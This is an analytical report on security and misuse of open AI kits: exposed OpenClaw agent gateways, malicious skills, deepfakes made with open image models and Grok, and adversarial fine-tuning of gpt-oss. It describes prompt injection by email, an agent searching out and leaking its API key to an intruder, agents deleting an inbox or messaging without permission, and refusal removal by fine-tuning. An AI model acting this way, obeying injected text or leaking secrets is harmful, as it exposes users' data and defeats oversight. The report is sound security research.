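The project then began catering to the people it had warned not to use it. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and announced on his blog, steipete, that he next wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use". In July, the project overhauled its setup process (OpenClaw, 2026). When it became a nonprofit foundation, it claimed 4.5 million "new claws" every week and said that many users had never written a line of code. That rate would come to 234 million a year, so a claw can hardly mean a new person. The claim about users who had never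 coded is easier to believe, because a maintainer says in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral* that a good proportion of the first-time contributions the project accepted came from non-developers.

The warning relied on readers to judge their own competence, and nothing stopped them from ignoring it. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, describe three barriers these users face: they don't recognise the risk, they can't tell from the documentation what to do about it, and they lack the skills to do it. A warning might help them recognise the risk, but it doesn't help with the other two barriers.

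### How a user ended up exposed

Cruz reconstructs the usual route. Suppose the clinic manager rents a $5 server so that the agent is always on.

1. Setup asks where the gateway should listen. "Loopback" accepts connections only from the same machine, "LAN" accepts them from any network the machine is on, and a third option admits only devices on a private network run through a service called Tailscale. Loopback would make the agent unreachable from home and Tailscale is one more thing to learn, so the manager picks "LAN". On a rented server, that can mean the whole internet.
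2. The manager opens the control panel in a browser, and it refuses to work over an unencrypted outside connection. The error message recommends Tailscale or a local connection, then names a setting, `allowInsecureAuth`, for people who "must" carry on without encryption.
3. The manager turns that setting on. A slightly more skilled user might instead install a proxy, a program that relays outside requests, on the same server. OpenClaw then took the relayed requests for local ones and could let strangers in with no login at all.
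4. With the setting on, OpenClaw still demands a password or token. It accepted the single letter "a".

OpenClaw had sensible protections at steps 2 and 4, and a manager who understood them would have stopped. They were obstacles to someone who only wanted the panel to load, and the error message explained how to get around the first. Developers in the encryption experiments treated example code similarly.

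Cruz also used Bitsight's own installation to test what an intruder could get. He asked the agent for its configuration file, which didn't reveal the password-like key for its language model. When he asked again, the agent ran a series of commands to search the machine until it found the key, then gave it to him.

### Was exposure the default?

Published accounts disagree about whether OpenClaw is open to the public by default. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, wrote that it exposes systems to public access unless the user makes "a few small tweaks". The project's documentation contradicts this for ordinary computers. *Gateway security*, a copy of the instructions from the brief period when the project was called Moltbot, gives the default as loopback, which accepts connections only from the same computer, and requires a token for any wider access. OpenClaw's current *Network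 exposure* page gives the same default. The manager's server was open because the manager chose the "LAN" setting.

Containers, which are partly sealed-off environments for running programs, are the exception. OpenClaw's *Security* states that the container versions listen on every network interface by default. They won't start that way without a login, and strangers on the internet can't normally reach them until somebody publishes the port. The exception is still awkward because experienced users often recommend containers to beginners as a precaution. *Network exposure* adds that the machine's ordinary firewall rules aren't the only ones that govern traffic to ports published through Docker, the most common container software. A careful beginner could use a container, set up a firewall, and wrongly believe the port was closed.

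*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) uses "default" in a different sense, calling such agents insecure by default because they read untrusted material, act on their own, accept extensions and have wide access to the computer. All of this is true even of an agent that listens only locally. The attack in the ADM+S Centre's own example required only that the agent read email. A researcher, Matvey Kukuy, emailed malicious instructions to an OpenClaw agent, which carried them out immediately.

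### Removing the no-password option

Until late January 2026, builders could switch off the gateway's login. The first release under the OpenClaw name removed that option and required a token or password, with an exception for Tailscale. This change is about the closest thing agent frameworks have had to a before-and-after test of a safer default.

Ideally, we would compare the share of exposed servers that let anyone in before the release with the share after it, but Bitsight counted servers by version and not by whether they had a login. Its counts do show that some people missed the change. Installations of Clawdbot fell, but the number of exposed Moltbot servers kept rising after OpenClaw had replaced it, although Moltbot had been the current version for only a few days. Cruz couldn't find out why, but people may have been following tutorials written that week.

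An invented example shows how much servers still running the old version could matter. Suppose 1,000 servers are exposed before the change, and 30% of them, or 300, have no login. Afterwards 10,000 are exposed, and 9,000 of those run the new version, which always requires a login. If 30% of the other 1,000 have no login, that is still 300 servers. The risk per system has fallen from 30% to 3%, but the total number of servers without a login is the same.

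The requirement also had gaps. According to a copy of the release notes on Hugging Face, the same release added a "dangerous" option that let builders bypass the control panel's device check. *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that versions before 2026.2.2 could skip the check on a connecting device if a token was present, whether or not it was valid. The entry rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Then, in February, *npm openclaw 2026.2.19* restored the no-login mode for people who deliberately chose it on a local-only gateway, and made the program generate a token automatically when the builder hadn't chosen whether to require a login.

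That last change probably protects beginners better than the January one, because the program won't generate a token as weak as "a". Later versions also closed most of the manager's route. OpenClaw now rejects requests through a local proxy that the builder hasn't configured, and the option to bypass the device check no longer works. A remote browser needs the owner's approval before it can connect. The gateway won't start with a blank password or a placeholder from published examples. It apparently will start with a short password. A separate security audit command warns about anything under 24 characters, but the manager would have to know about it and run it.

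### Counting the exposed servers

Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported more than 21,000 exposed OpenClaw servers. Bitsight reported more than 30,000, the security company SecurityScorecard more than 135,000, and later reports 500,000. These figures don't reliably show growth, because they came from different organisations and a change of method can alter such a count enormously.

Bitsight's general scanner covers hundreds of ports on every machine and takes a long time to check them all. Between 1 and 27 January, it found almost 1,000 distinct OpenClaw servers, including about 350 on the last day. Bitsight then built a probe that checked the whole internet every day for OpenClaw and its earlier versions on a single port, 18789. The probe found more than 30,000 servers between 27 January and 8 February. Part of the increase was real, since the daily count rose by 177% from 27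 to 28 January alone. But Cruz says the earlier figure included only the servers that the slower scanner had happened to find.

The 30,000 is also cumulative, so it includes servers that were deleted within a day or so. Fewer were online at any one moment. But the probe would have missed gateways behind a proxy on another port, which were the most dangerous group because they might have had no login at all.

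We can't calculate the share of builders who exposed their agents from these counts, because nobody knows how many people were running OpenClaw in early February. If there were a million, 30,000 would be 3%. Readers also had some reason to distrust the circulating evidence, because a widely shared map of OpenClaw servers actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

Bitsight matched some of the servers to their owners. Most of these belonged to the technology sector, which includes hosting companies that rent out cheap servers, but some were in healthcare, finance and government.

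### From exposed to harmed

A server is exposed if a stranger can reach its gateway. It is exploitable if the stranger can also get in, by guessing the password or using an unpatched flaw. Its owner is harmed only if someone does get in and takes or breaks something. The large figures are all counts of exposed servers. Bitsight didn't try to enter other people's servers, so it can't tell how many had weak passwords.

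Attackers can also exploit a server that isn't exposed. Before version 2026.1.29, OpenClaw accepted a gateway address from a web link, connected to it without asking the user, and sent its access token. Zheng and colleagues explain that an attacker only had to get the user to click a prepared link. With the token, the attacker could control the agent and run programs on the user's machine, even if the user had chosen loopback.

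Attackers were looking for exposed machines. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and recorded the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried to manipulate the language model, while the more sophisticated ones skipped it and attacked the gateway's login and command functions directly. Zheng and colleagues say the journalist Brian Krebs reported in March that hundreds of control panels were leaking complete configuration files, including keys and access tokens. That is far fewer than 30,000, though his investigation may have covered only some of the exposed machines.

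Nobody seems to have counted the people harmed, but individual accounts suggest that many were harmed without any attacker being involved. One Reddit user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million paid tokens in six hours. Another Reddit user's agent began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. A director at Meta, who presumably knew more about AI than the clinic manager does, said OpenClaw had deleted her entire inbox, according to the Times of India.

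### What users and developers reported

The Reddit stories come from *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, a study at York University in Toronto. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) began with more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and used two language models to pick out those about security. People then read the 1,218 posts that both models had chosen and found 162 that described a concrete concern. The study also included 180 of the 358 issues tagged as security on OpenClaw's GitHub page. The team labelled each report using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, often with several labels per report. They sorted the resulting 521 labels, of 59 types, into eight groups.

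| Group | Labels | Share | Typical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | An open gateway, or an agent with too many permissions |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Chats, files or keys visible to the wrong people |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text that changes what the agent does |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | A malicious or unsafe add-on |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Passwords stored in plain text files |
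| Network | 22 | 4.2% | A service listening where it shouldn't |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | A loop that runs up a bill |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | No record of what the agent did |

Akhond and colleagues stress that they did not confirm these reports as exploitable vulnerabilities. Some aren't first-hand. One post repeats the news that more than 900 gateways were leaking keys, and the sentence in the paper's title comes from a post about what a malicious email *could* do. The table therefore measures what people were worried about at least as much as what went wrong. A single problem that made headlines in February might have produced dozens of labels.

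The study may also have missed many relevant posts. To check their filter, the researchers read 200 random posts that both models had rejected, and none was relevant. That is reassuring, but if 1.5% of rejected posts were relevant, a sample of 200 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the check can't confidently rule out rates below that. Across some 24,000 rejected posts, 1.5% would be around 360, more than twice the number the study found. Akhond and colleagues rightly treat their counts as a minimum.

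Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 pieces of security advice from the comments. The most common advice was to limit the agent's access (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the machine (17%). One commenter gives the agent a GitHub token that lets it propose changes but not make them. This is good advice, and it shows that skilled users were helping others for free, but following it requires knowing what a token is and where to restrict it. Akhond and colleagues argue that people kept repeating such tips because the built-in safeguards were weak or missing, and that the framework should provide them by default.

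Testing also suggests that those safeguards are weak. Zheng and colleagues cite an evaluation of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's standard protections held 17% of the time on average. That is a low figure for software whose users often add no protections of their own, though real attackers may be less inventive than security researchers.

### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw users can extend the agent with "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code for new tasks. Users share skills on a marketplace called ClawHub, which in its first months let anyone submit one and did not require review. A skill runs with whatever access the agent has, so a skill advertised for organizing a calendar can also read any passwords the agent can access.

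Attackers noticed quickly, and Li, Shu and colleagues describe a campaign known as ClawHavoc. The security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. The total reached 1,184 as the investigation widened. Someone who installed ten skills at random from the first batch would have had about a 72% chance (1 − 0.88¹⁰) of getting at least one malicious skill. In practice, people pick skills that look popular, but the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly warns in 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* against installing the most popular skill without reading it. Data scientists in an earlier study made the same mistake when they trusted an analysis tool because it was public and widely used.

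People who installed OpenClaw to avoid technical work can't reasonably be expected to read each skill, so the project turned to automatic scanners. These are useful but disagree with one another. Zheng and colleagues analyzed 67,453 submissions to ClawHub with three scanners. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner and just 0.69% by all three. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, so it can miss harmful instructions written in plain English, whereas SkillSpector looks at what the instructions would lead an agent to do.

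The scanner also raises false alarms. In one month of spring 2026, OpenClaw's team closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. The defaults have become stricter since spring. In *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, the program refuses to install plugins and some skill components when its built-in scan finds a critical danger or fails to finish. A builder can override this with the option `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`.

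Zheng and colleagues built Aegis4All, a skill that checks the settings for non-technical users and guides them through repairs. It might well help, but beginners would have to install it to protect themselves from untrustworthy skills, and they can't judge whether it is trustworthy any better than they can judge other skills.

### How fast the fixes came

Steinberger answers his critics that openness quickly made OpenClaw safer. The one-click flaw is a good example. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, researchers at DepthFirst found it in late January, and the project released a fix before SecurityWeek described the flaw publicly on 3 February. Discovery was much slower in other open-source AI projects, where the median vulnerability in an outside package stayed undisclosed for more than four years.

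Steinberger writes that people filed 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, about twelve a day. The project published 535 as genuine and rejected 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Many of those 95 objected that the agent could run commands, which it was designed to do. Public review produced hundreds of real findings, but the maintainers had to separate them from a larger number of invalid reports, and a smaller team might not have kept up.

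A flaw in OpenClaw's connection to BlueBubbles, a program that links it to Apple's messaging service, illustrates the difficulty reviewers faced. The connection trusted any request that seemed to come from the same machine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) explains that a proxy made outside requests look local, so they bypassed the password. The same mistaken assumption, in a different part of the program, exposed users who put the control panel behind a proxy.

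It's harder to say how much of the improvement was due to openness, because OpenClaw's fame also attracted help that few open projects get. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent contributed engineers or security work, and OpenAI supplied its own tool for finding flaws. OpenCog's code was just as open, but hardly anyone helped fix it. The assumption that outsiders will review and fix open code seems to hold for OpenClaw, but because OpenClaw is the most-watched agent project in the world, it is weak evidence that the assumption holds elsewhere.

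Attackers could read the code as well. The researchers running the decoy server noticed that every function the visitors probed existed in OpenClaw's source. Some visitors also tried to make the server fall back to an older version of its communication protocol, from before a fix. Publishing a fix reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then exploit it on systems that haven't been updated, and the Moltbot installations show that some people were slow to update.

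Steinberger also objects to how some researchers test the program. For *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He complains that they had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad access, and that the headlines left this out. He is right that such a test shows little about the defaults. But the manager had switched off a guardrail too, and the test may be fairly realistic for users who do that. He adds that OpenClaw is designed for "one trusted person per agent", so anyone who shares an agent shares everything it can reach. A clinic where four receptionists message the same agent would break that rule without knowing about it.

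### Would a hosted kit have been safer?

Several of these failures could hardly happen with a hosted agent builder. The company runs the server, so the clinic manager has no network setting to get wrong, and nobody can keep using an outdated version.

Hosted kits can have flaws too. ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder, a hosted kit from OpenAI, had one in July 2026. A flaw in a hosted service can affect all its customers at once, however careful they are, whereas most strangers couldn't reach an OpenClaw user who had stayed on loopback. An email with hidden instructions is a threat to any agent that reads email, whoever owns the server.

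The number of reported flaws doesn't show which kind of kit did better. OpenClaw published 535 security reports in under four months because anyone could inspect it and its users needed to know when to update. A company can fix its own servers without customers doing anything or hearing about it, so a short public record may reflect good security or just less disclosure. A fair comparison would count the customers who lost data or money under each arrangement, per thousand agents with similar access. Without those figures, the case for hosting is that it rules out certain mistakes. That case is strong for non-experts, since exposing the gateway to the internet was one of the most common mistakes in setting up OpenClaw. It's weaker for an expert who would have set up the gateway properly and gains little from giving a company access to patients' messages.

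Companies also build hosted products from the open code, which makes the choice less clear-cut. In February, Willison (2026) quoted the founder of ai.com promising a secure version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skills. Willison thought the product looked like vaporware, since visitors could only reserve a name. Microsoft has since built its Scout agents on OpenClaw and added its own security controls. Such products can give beginners the safer setup and still benefit from the public search for flaws, though a flaw in the shared code could affect both their users and people who run OpenClaw themselves.

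### OpenClaw's security by December 2026

Steinberger once released OpenClaw alone, but the project now has paid staff, scripted releases and a public security roadmap. The roadmap separates protections already in place from those still in progress or at the research stage, which makes it more candid than most such documents. Two releases in late April went so badly that the project published an apology of sorts, titled "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week". It later added a slower-moving release channel for people who need stability more than new features.

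By late November, OpenClaw's blog had also reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had completed a broad audit through an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. The audit is probably more useful than another few hundred volunteer reports, because auditors are paid to examine the dull parts of a program as well as the parts likely to attract attention. The scanners that check every skill and plugin uploaded to ClawHub had also come to include Tencent's AI security tool. The project's documentation still describes its web interface as for local use only and "not hardened for public exposure".

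OpenClaw's audience has kept widening. The blog profiles a man from a family pest-control business who helps other local companies get started with OpenClaw. The framework's newest feature, Multiplayer, is meant to let people work with agents together. Before Multiplayer, the advice was to limit each agent to one trusted person. Small companies will now share agents on purpose, and how safe that is depends on whether Multiplayer keeps each user's permissions separate by default.

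## Image-model kits and the making of deepfakes

The clinic manager exposed an OpenClaw server by mistake, but someone who uses an image model to make a sexual picture of a coworker does it deliberately. Such pictures are one kind of deepfake, a synthetic image or video of a real, identifiable person that looks authentic. Making a convincing deepfake used to take considerable skill. Open image models have removed most of that requirement, so they show what can happen when a kit reaches people who intend harm and know very little about AI.

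### How a small file adds a likeness

Stable Diffusion (2022) and Flux (August 2024) are open-weight models that turn a written description into a picture. They can draw a woman in a red coat, but are much less reliable at drawing a particular woman.

An add-on file can supply the missing likeness. Most of these files are adapters of a kind called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Each layer of a model contains a large grid of weights, *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin grids:

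*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. If *B* is 4,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,000, together they contain 128,000, or 0.8% as many. Training *B* and *A* takes far less memory than training all of *W*, and the resulting file is easy to share. The original model can already render bodies, light and clothing, so the file only has to add what is distinctive about one face.

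According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), makers of these files report using as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertises a training time of 15 minutes on consumer hardware. Once someone shares a file, other people can use it without collecting pictures or training anything.

### What the Oxford study counted

Hawkins and his colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute wanted to know how many such models were publicly available. They began with Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, and collected data on every model whose maker had tagged it "Celebrity". There were 34,439, which had been downloaded a total of 14.9 million times. One person had uploaded 975 of them, and about half of the uploaders had shared only one.

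The researchers examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. They judged from names and descriptions that the makers of about 2,080 variants intended them to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. Most of the popular "Celebrity" models were of actors and musicians, but one model in the wider collection depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

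File counts are a poor measure of harm. One download might lead to thousands of abusive pictures, a harmless joke or nothing at all. Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any pictures, for good ethical reasons, so they couldn't test what the models produce. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so makers had a reason to avoid those words. The counts also leave out files that people shared privately.

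### Victims who aren't famous

The number of celebrity files is a poor measure of the danger to everyone else. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make sexual images. Their classifiers identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, of which 55.8% showed people who weren't celebrities. They compare this with 4.7% in earlier studies and conclude that abusers' targets have shifted. Some of the difference probably comes from where researchers looked, since the earlier work included a site that allowed only deepfakes of celebrities.

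Private victims are common on that board, though. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there and found that 86% asked for synthetic sexual images. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

Abusers may not need an add-on for these victims, because some open models can turn a single photograph into a short video. Cui and colleagues attributed 66.5% of the videos to one such model, Wan. A coworker with no files on Civitai can therefore be a victim, as can a film star who might have dozens.

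### Why better documentation and defaults don't help

Clear instructions and careful defaults help builders who want a safe system, but a person making a sexual deepfake wants what the safeguards are meant to prevent.

Stable Diffusion has an optional filter that detects harmful pictures. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict, including pornography and copyright infringement. Of the 1,141 that were complete models rather than add-ons, only 45 came with the filter, and eight of those had descriptions explaining how to turn it off.

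Documentation can add to the risk. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 comments from another 4chan board, including those of 71 named users who started posting generated images during the study. Before they started, 40 of them had interacted with people who shared guides or answered technical questions. This doesn't prove that the teaching led them to start, since there is no matching figure for users who never did. But a good tutorial plausibly helps these people as much as it helps a clinic. Cui and colleagues found users sharing a general guide to making videos with Wan that wasn't about sexual content.

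Goertzel and Pitt hoped that lack of skill would hold back terrorists, and it still held some people back here. The researchers counted only 62 successful requests out of 17,702 for images on the second board.

### Hosting bans and payment companies

Since these builders won't restrain themselves, others have tried to restrict what they can obtain. *Video Deepfake Abuse*, a 2025 paper on companies' choices, argues that distribution sites are mainly responsible for how accessible harmful models are.

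Civitai's early rules prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, but the site mainly policed the example pictures on a model's page, so a maker could get around the rule by showing the person fully dressed there. In August 2024 it also banned paid requests for depictions of real people. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 paid requests from before and after the ban and found 323 for depictions of real people, about nine in ten of them women. Such requests continued after the ban. Civitai seems to have enforced another rule much better, as Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic depictions of children.

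Payment companies had more effect. Civitai stopped taking card payments on 23 May 2025 after losing its processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it also banned all models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Many model makers moved to a rival, Tensor.Art, which soon faced the same pressure and restricted celebrity models and pornography.

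This pressure worked because the sites needed card payments. Cutting off the model makers' income would probably have done much less, since tips for all the "Celebrity" models on Civitai came to only about $1,500. The pressure also affected more than deepfakes, because Tensor.Art's restriction covered pornography that involved no real person.

Many of the banned files reappeared elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes users re-uploading them to Hugging Face. Others remained available through an archive that lists copies of models from many sites. Wang and colleagues found that additions to the archive surged on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai announced an earlier set of stricter rules. Of the 8,318 harmful models they found there, 997 were no longer on Civitai. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the explicit models people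 shared through one archive had been deleted elsewhere at least once.

These figures don't show that bans are useless, because both studies began with files that were still available and so couldn't count the ones that had disappeared for good. The 5,000 or so files on Hugging Face are about a seventh of the number in the Oxford study. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that makers were running out of easy places to host their work. In July 2025, one forum user complained of being unable to find files for two celebrities since the Civitai ban. Wang and colleagues found only 935 real-person models on eight sites in 2026, but they searched so differently from the Oxford team that much of the apparent fall may not be real.

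The ban probably made these files harder for casual users to find but did much less to stop people who knew where to ask. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that it pushed tool sharing onto 4chan, where mentions of the tools rose briefly in July and August 2025. But their data start in June, after the ban, so they can't compare these mentions with the level before it.

### Filtered training data

Developers can also leave sexual images out of a model's training data. Wan's developers report filtering out inappropriate content, yet most of the videos on the board that Cui and colleagues studied were made with Wan. One person can fine-tune the model to restore the missing ability and share the result for others to use. Filtering may still have delayed the abuse or deterred some people. To find out, researchers would need to compare Wan with an otherwise similar model trained on unfiltered data.

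### Criminal law

The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including synthetic ones, of people without their consent, and gave websites until May 2026 to set up a process for removing them. A week after the vote, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down because a service provider had dropped it.

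Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined whether activity then fell on three other sites. For each site they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of sections that weren't devoted to deepfakes. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched the deepfake section before the vote, then calculated the gap between the two in each later week:

gap = posts in the deepfake section − Σ *wⱼ* × posts in section *j*

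The gap averaged 3,294 extra posts a week on 4chan, 737 on the second site and 103 in the third site's section for AI-generated content. The paper concludes that the vote and the closure moved activity to other sites without suppressing it.

The safer conclusion is that deepfake activity on these three sites showed no sign of a general fall. AI tools were improving throughout 2025, which would have increased posting in the deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison. On the second site, the rise began in March, before the vote. The 4chan board diverged from its control more than any of nine comparison boards did from theirs, but it had a one-in-ten chance of ranking first even if nothing unusual happened there, so that result could easily be chance. The data end in September 2025, months before websites had to have a removal process.

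The Act applies to people who publish the images and to sites that host them. Medeiros and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover people who make the tools or teach others to use them. Some forum users said they had moved to private groups because of the law. They were evading it, but a picture in a private group may at least reach fewer people.

### Ordinary uses of the same kits

About 86% of the Stable Diffusion and Flux variants that the Oxford team examined weren't for depicting real people, and only about 4% had names that advertised sexual content. On Civitai, 30% of the paid requests were for fictional characters, and others were for logos, mascots and T-shirt designs. Even *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, which is highly critical of how people use Civitai, calls the creative opportunities from methods like LoRA unprecedented.

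Developers who release image-model kits can't easily support legitimate uses while preventing deepfakes, because both can require the same capability. An illustrator who wants the same character on every page of a comic needs a model that can learn one face from a few pictures, and so does a harasser who wants to make deepfakes of someone.

### Grok's sexual images

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can refuse requests, but only if it chooses to. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began publicly asking it to undress people in photographs, using an editing feature xAI had recently added.

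The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. About 65% were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, and 101 appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a separate estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

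With a sample that large, the sampling error on the 65% figure is less than one percentage point. The content of the images is less certain. Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images* notes that the nonprofit didn't examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. Many users asked for bikinis, so the total isn't comparable with the explicit images on 4chan.

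X limited Grok's image feature to paying users around 8 January and added further blocks over the following days. Nobody can impose such limits on copies of Stable Diffusion that people run on their own computers. But Grok's users hadn't needed to download a model, find an add-on or read a guide. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the standalone Grok app still undressed people after X had tightened its rules. Abusers were already discussing Grok in the second half of 2025, when it accounted for 12.9% of all mentions of models in the 4chan comments, compared with 11.7% for Stable Diffusion.

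### How much harm did open release add?

On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, their detector attributed 42% of the fully synthetic pictures to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux. If those attributions are right, people made at least 57% of these pictures with open models. Open release caused a smaller share, because some makers would otherwise have used something else. If half of the people using open models would have switched to a hosted tool and made just as many pictures, open release would have added about 29% of the total.

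Nobody knows what proportion of users would have switched. Grok's popularity suggests that some would have, but probably not all, since the users Medeiros and colleagues studied preferred tools they could run and customise themselves and were often hostile to commercial "nudify" apps.

Some hosted services also depend on open release. Wang and colleagues found two companies offering access to 3,930 of the harmful models on their own servers. Their customers never download a model, but the services exist because other people could download, adapt and share models.

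People could already make celebrity models with Stable Diffusion, but uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Some of these may have been new versions of older files, so the number of people depicted may have grown more slowly. The increase still suggests that releasing a better open model can add to the harm even when an earlier one can't be withdrawn.

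## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of open models: gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

People made sexual deepfakes with Wan even though its developers had tried to keep sexual images out of its training data. The internet is full of pornography, so anyone could find enough images to train the missing ability back in. Instructions for making a virus more dangerous are much scarcer, so leaving them out might work better. If it does, an open model could keep some of its safety even when people build with it carelessly or try to make it unsafe.

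### Refusing and not knowing

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Safety training comes later and mainly changes what the model does with that knowledge. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may still have the explanation stored in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that calls the effect of this later training a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. The paper also reports that a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the weights, are enough to defeat existing methods for making safeguards resist tampering.

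If the developer removes virology from the training data before pretraining, the model has no knowledge of it for an attacker to recover. The attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which requires the right texts and enough understanding to choose them. Removing the data also protects against accidents. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its after-care leaflets may weaken the model's refusals, but the leaflets won't teach it virology.

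### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model in two sizes, in August 2025. Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open model by measuring how often it refused harmful requests, which shows little about what it will do after someone has altered it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger version in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch but had expertise in machine learning and over a million dollars to spend on computing.

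They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and its general ability hardly changed, so refusal training would not have stopped an attacker who did the same. They then trained one copy further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

The biology training noticeably improved the model's performance. OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about as good as o3 on average and three to five points better than the existing open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It still did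 worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Among open models, the altered gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, though often by a small margin. When Wallace and colleagues tested the released version without a browser, at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched it on most of the tests. They hadn't given the other models any adversarial training, so gpt-oss probably added less than the comparison suggests.

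The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level competition puzzles rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly through ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker might manage that many when searching public code in private, but would find it hard to hide them on a live system.

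OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was possible, and it published the model partly on that basis. OpenAI was judging its own product, though it sought outside feedback and used a much tougher method than counting refusals.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI's study compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with other open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, later published scores that partly fill this gap. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, gpt-oss scored 49.5 and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 35.5. On CVE-Bench, which uses real software flaws, they scored 42.2 and 36.0. Neither gpt-oss score shows that the model was dangerous, but it may have added more to the hacking ability of open models than to their biology ability, and OpenAI's study wasn't designed to detect that.

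### How much data a developer has to remove

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. After removing both models' refusals, they found gpt-oss about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving had no visible effect.

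This isn't very surprising, because the same fact usually appears in many places. If each document has a 50% chance of being removed, a fact that appears in five documents disappears completely only one time in 32. With twenty documents, the chance is about one in a million.

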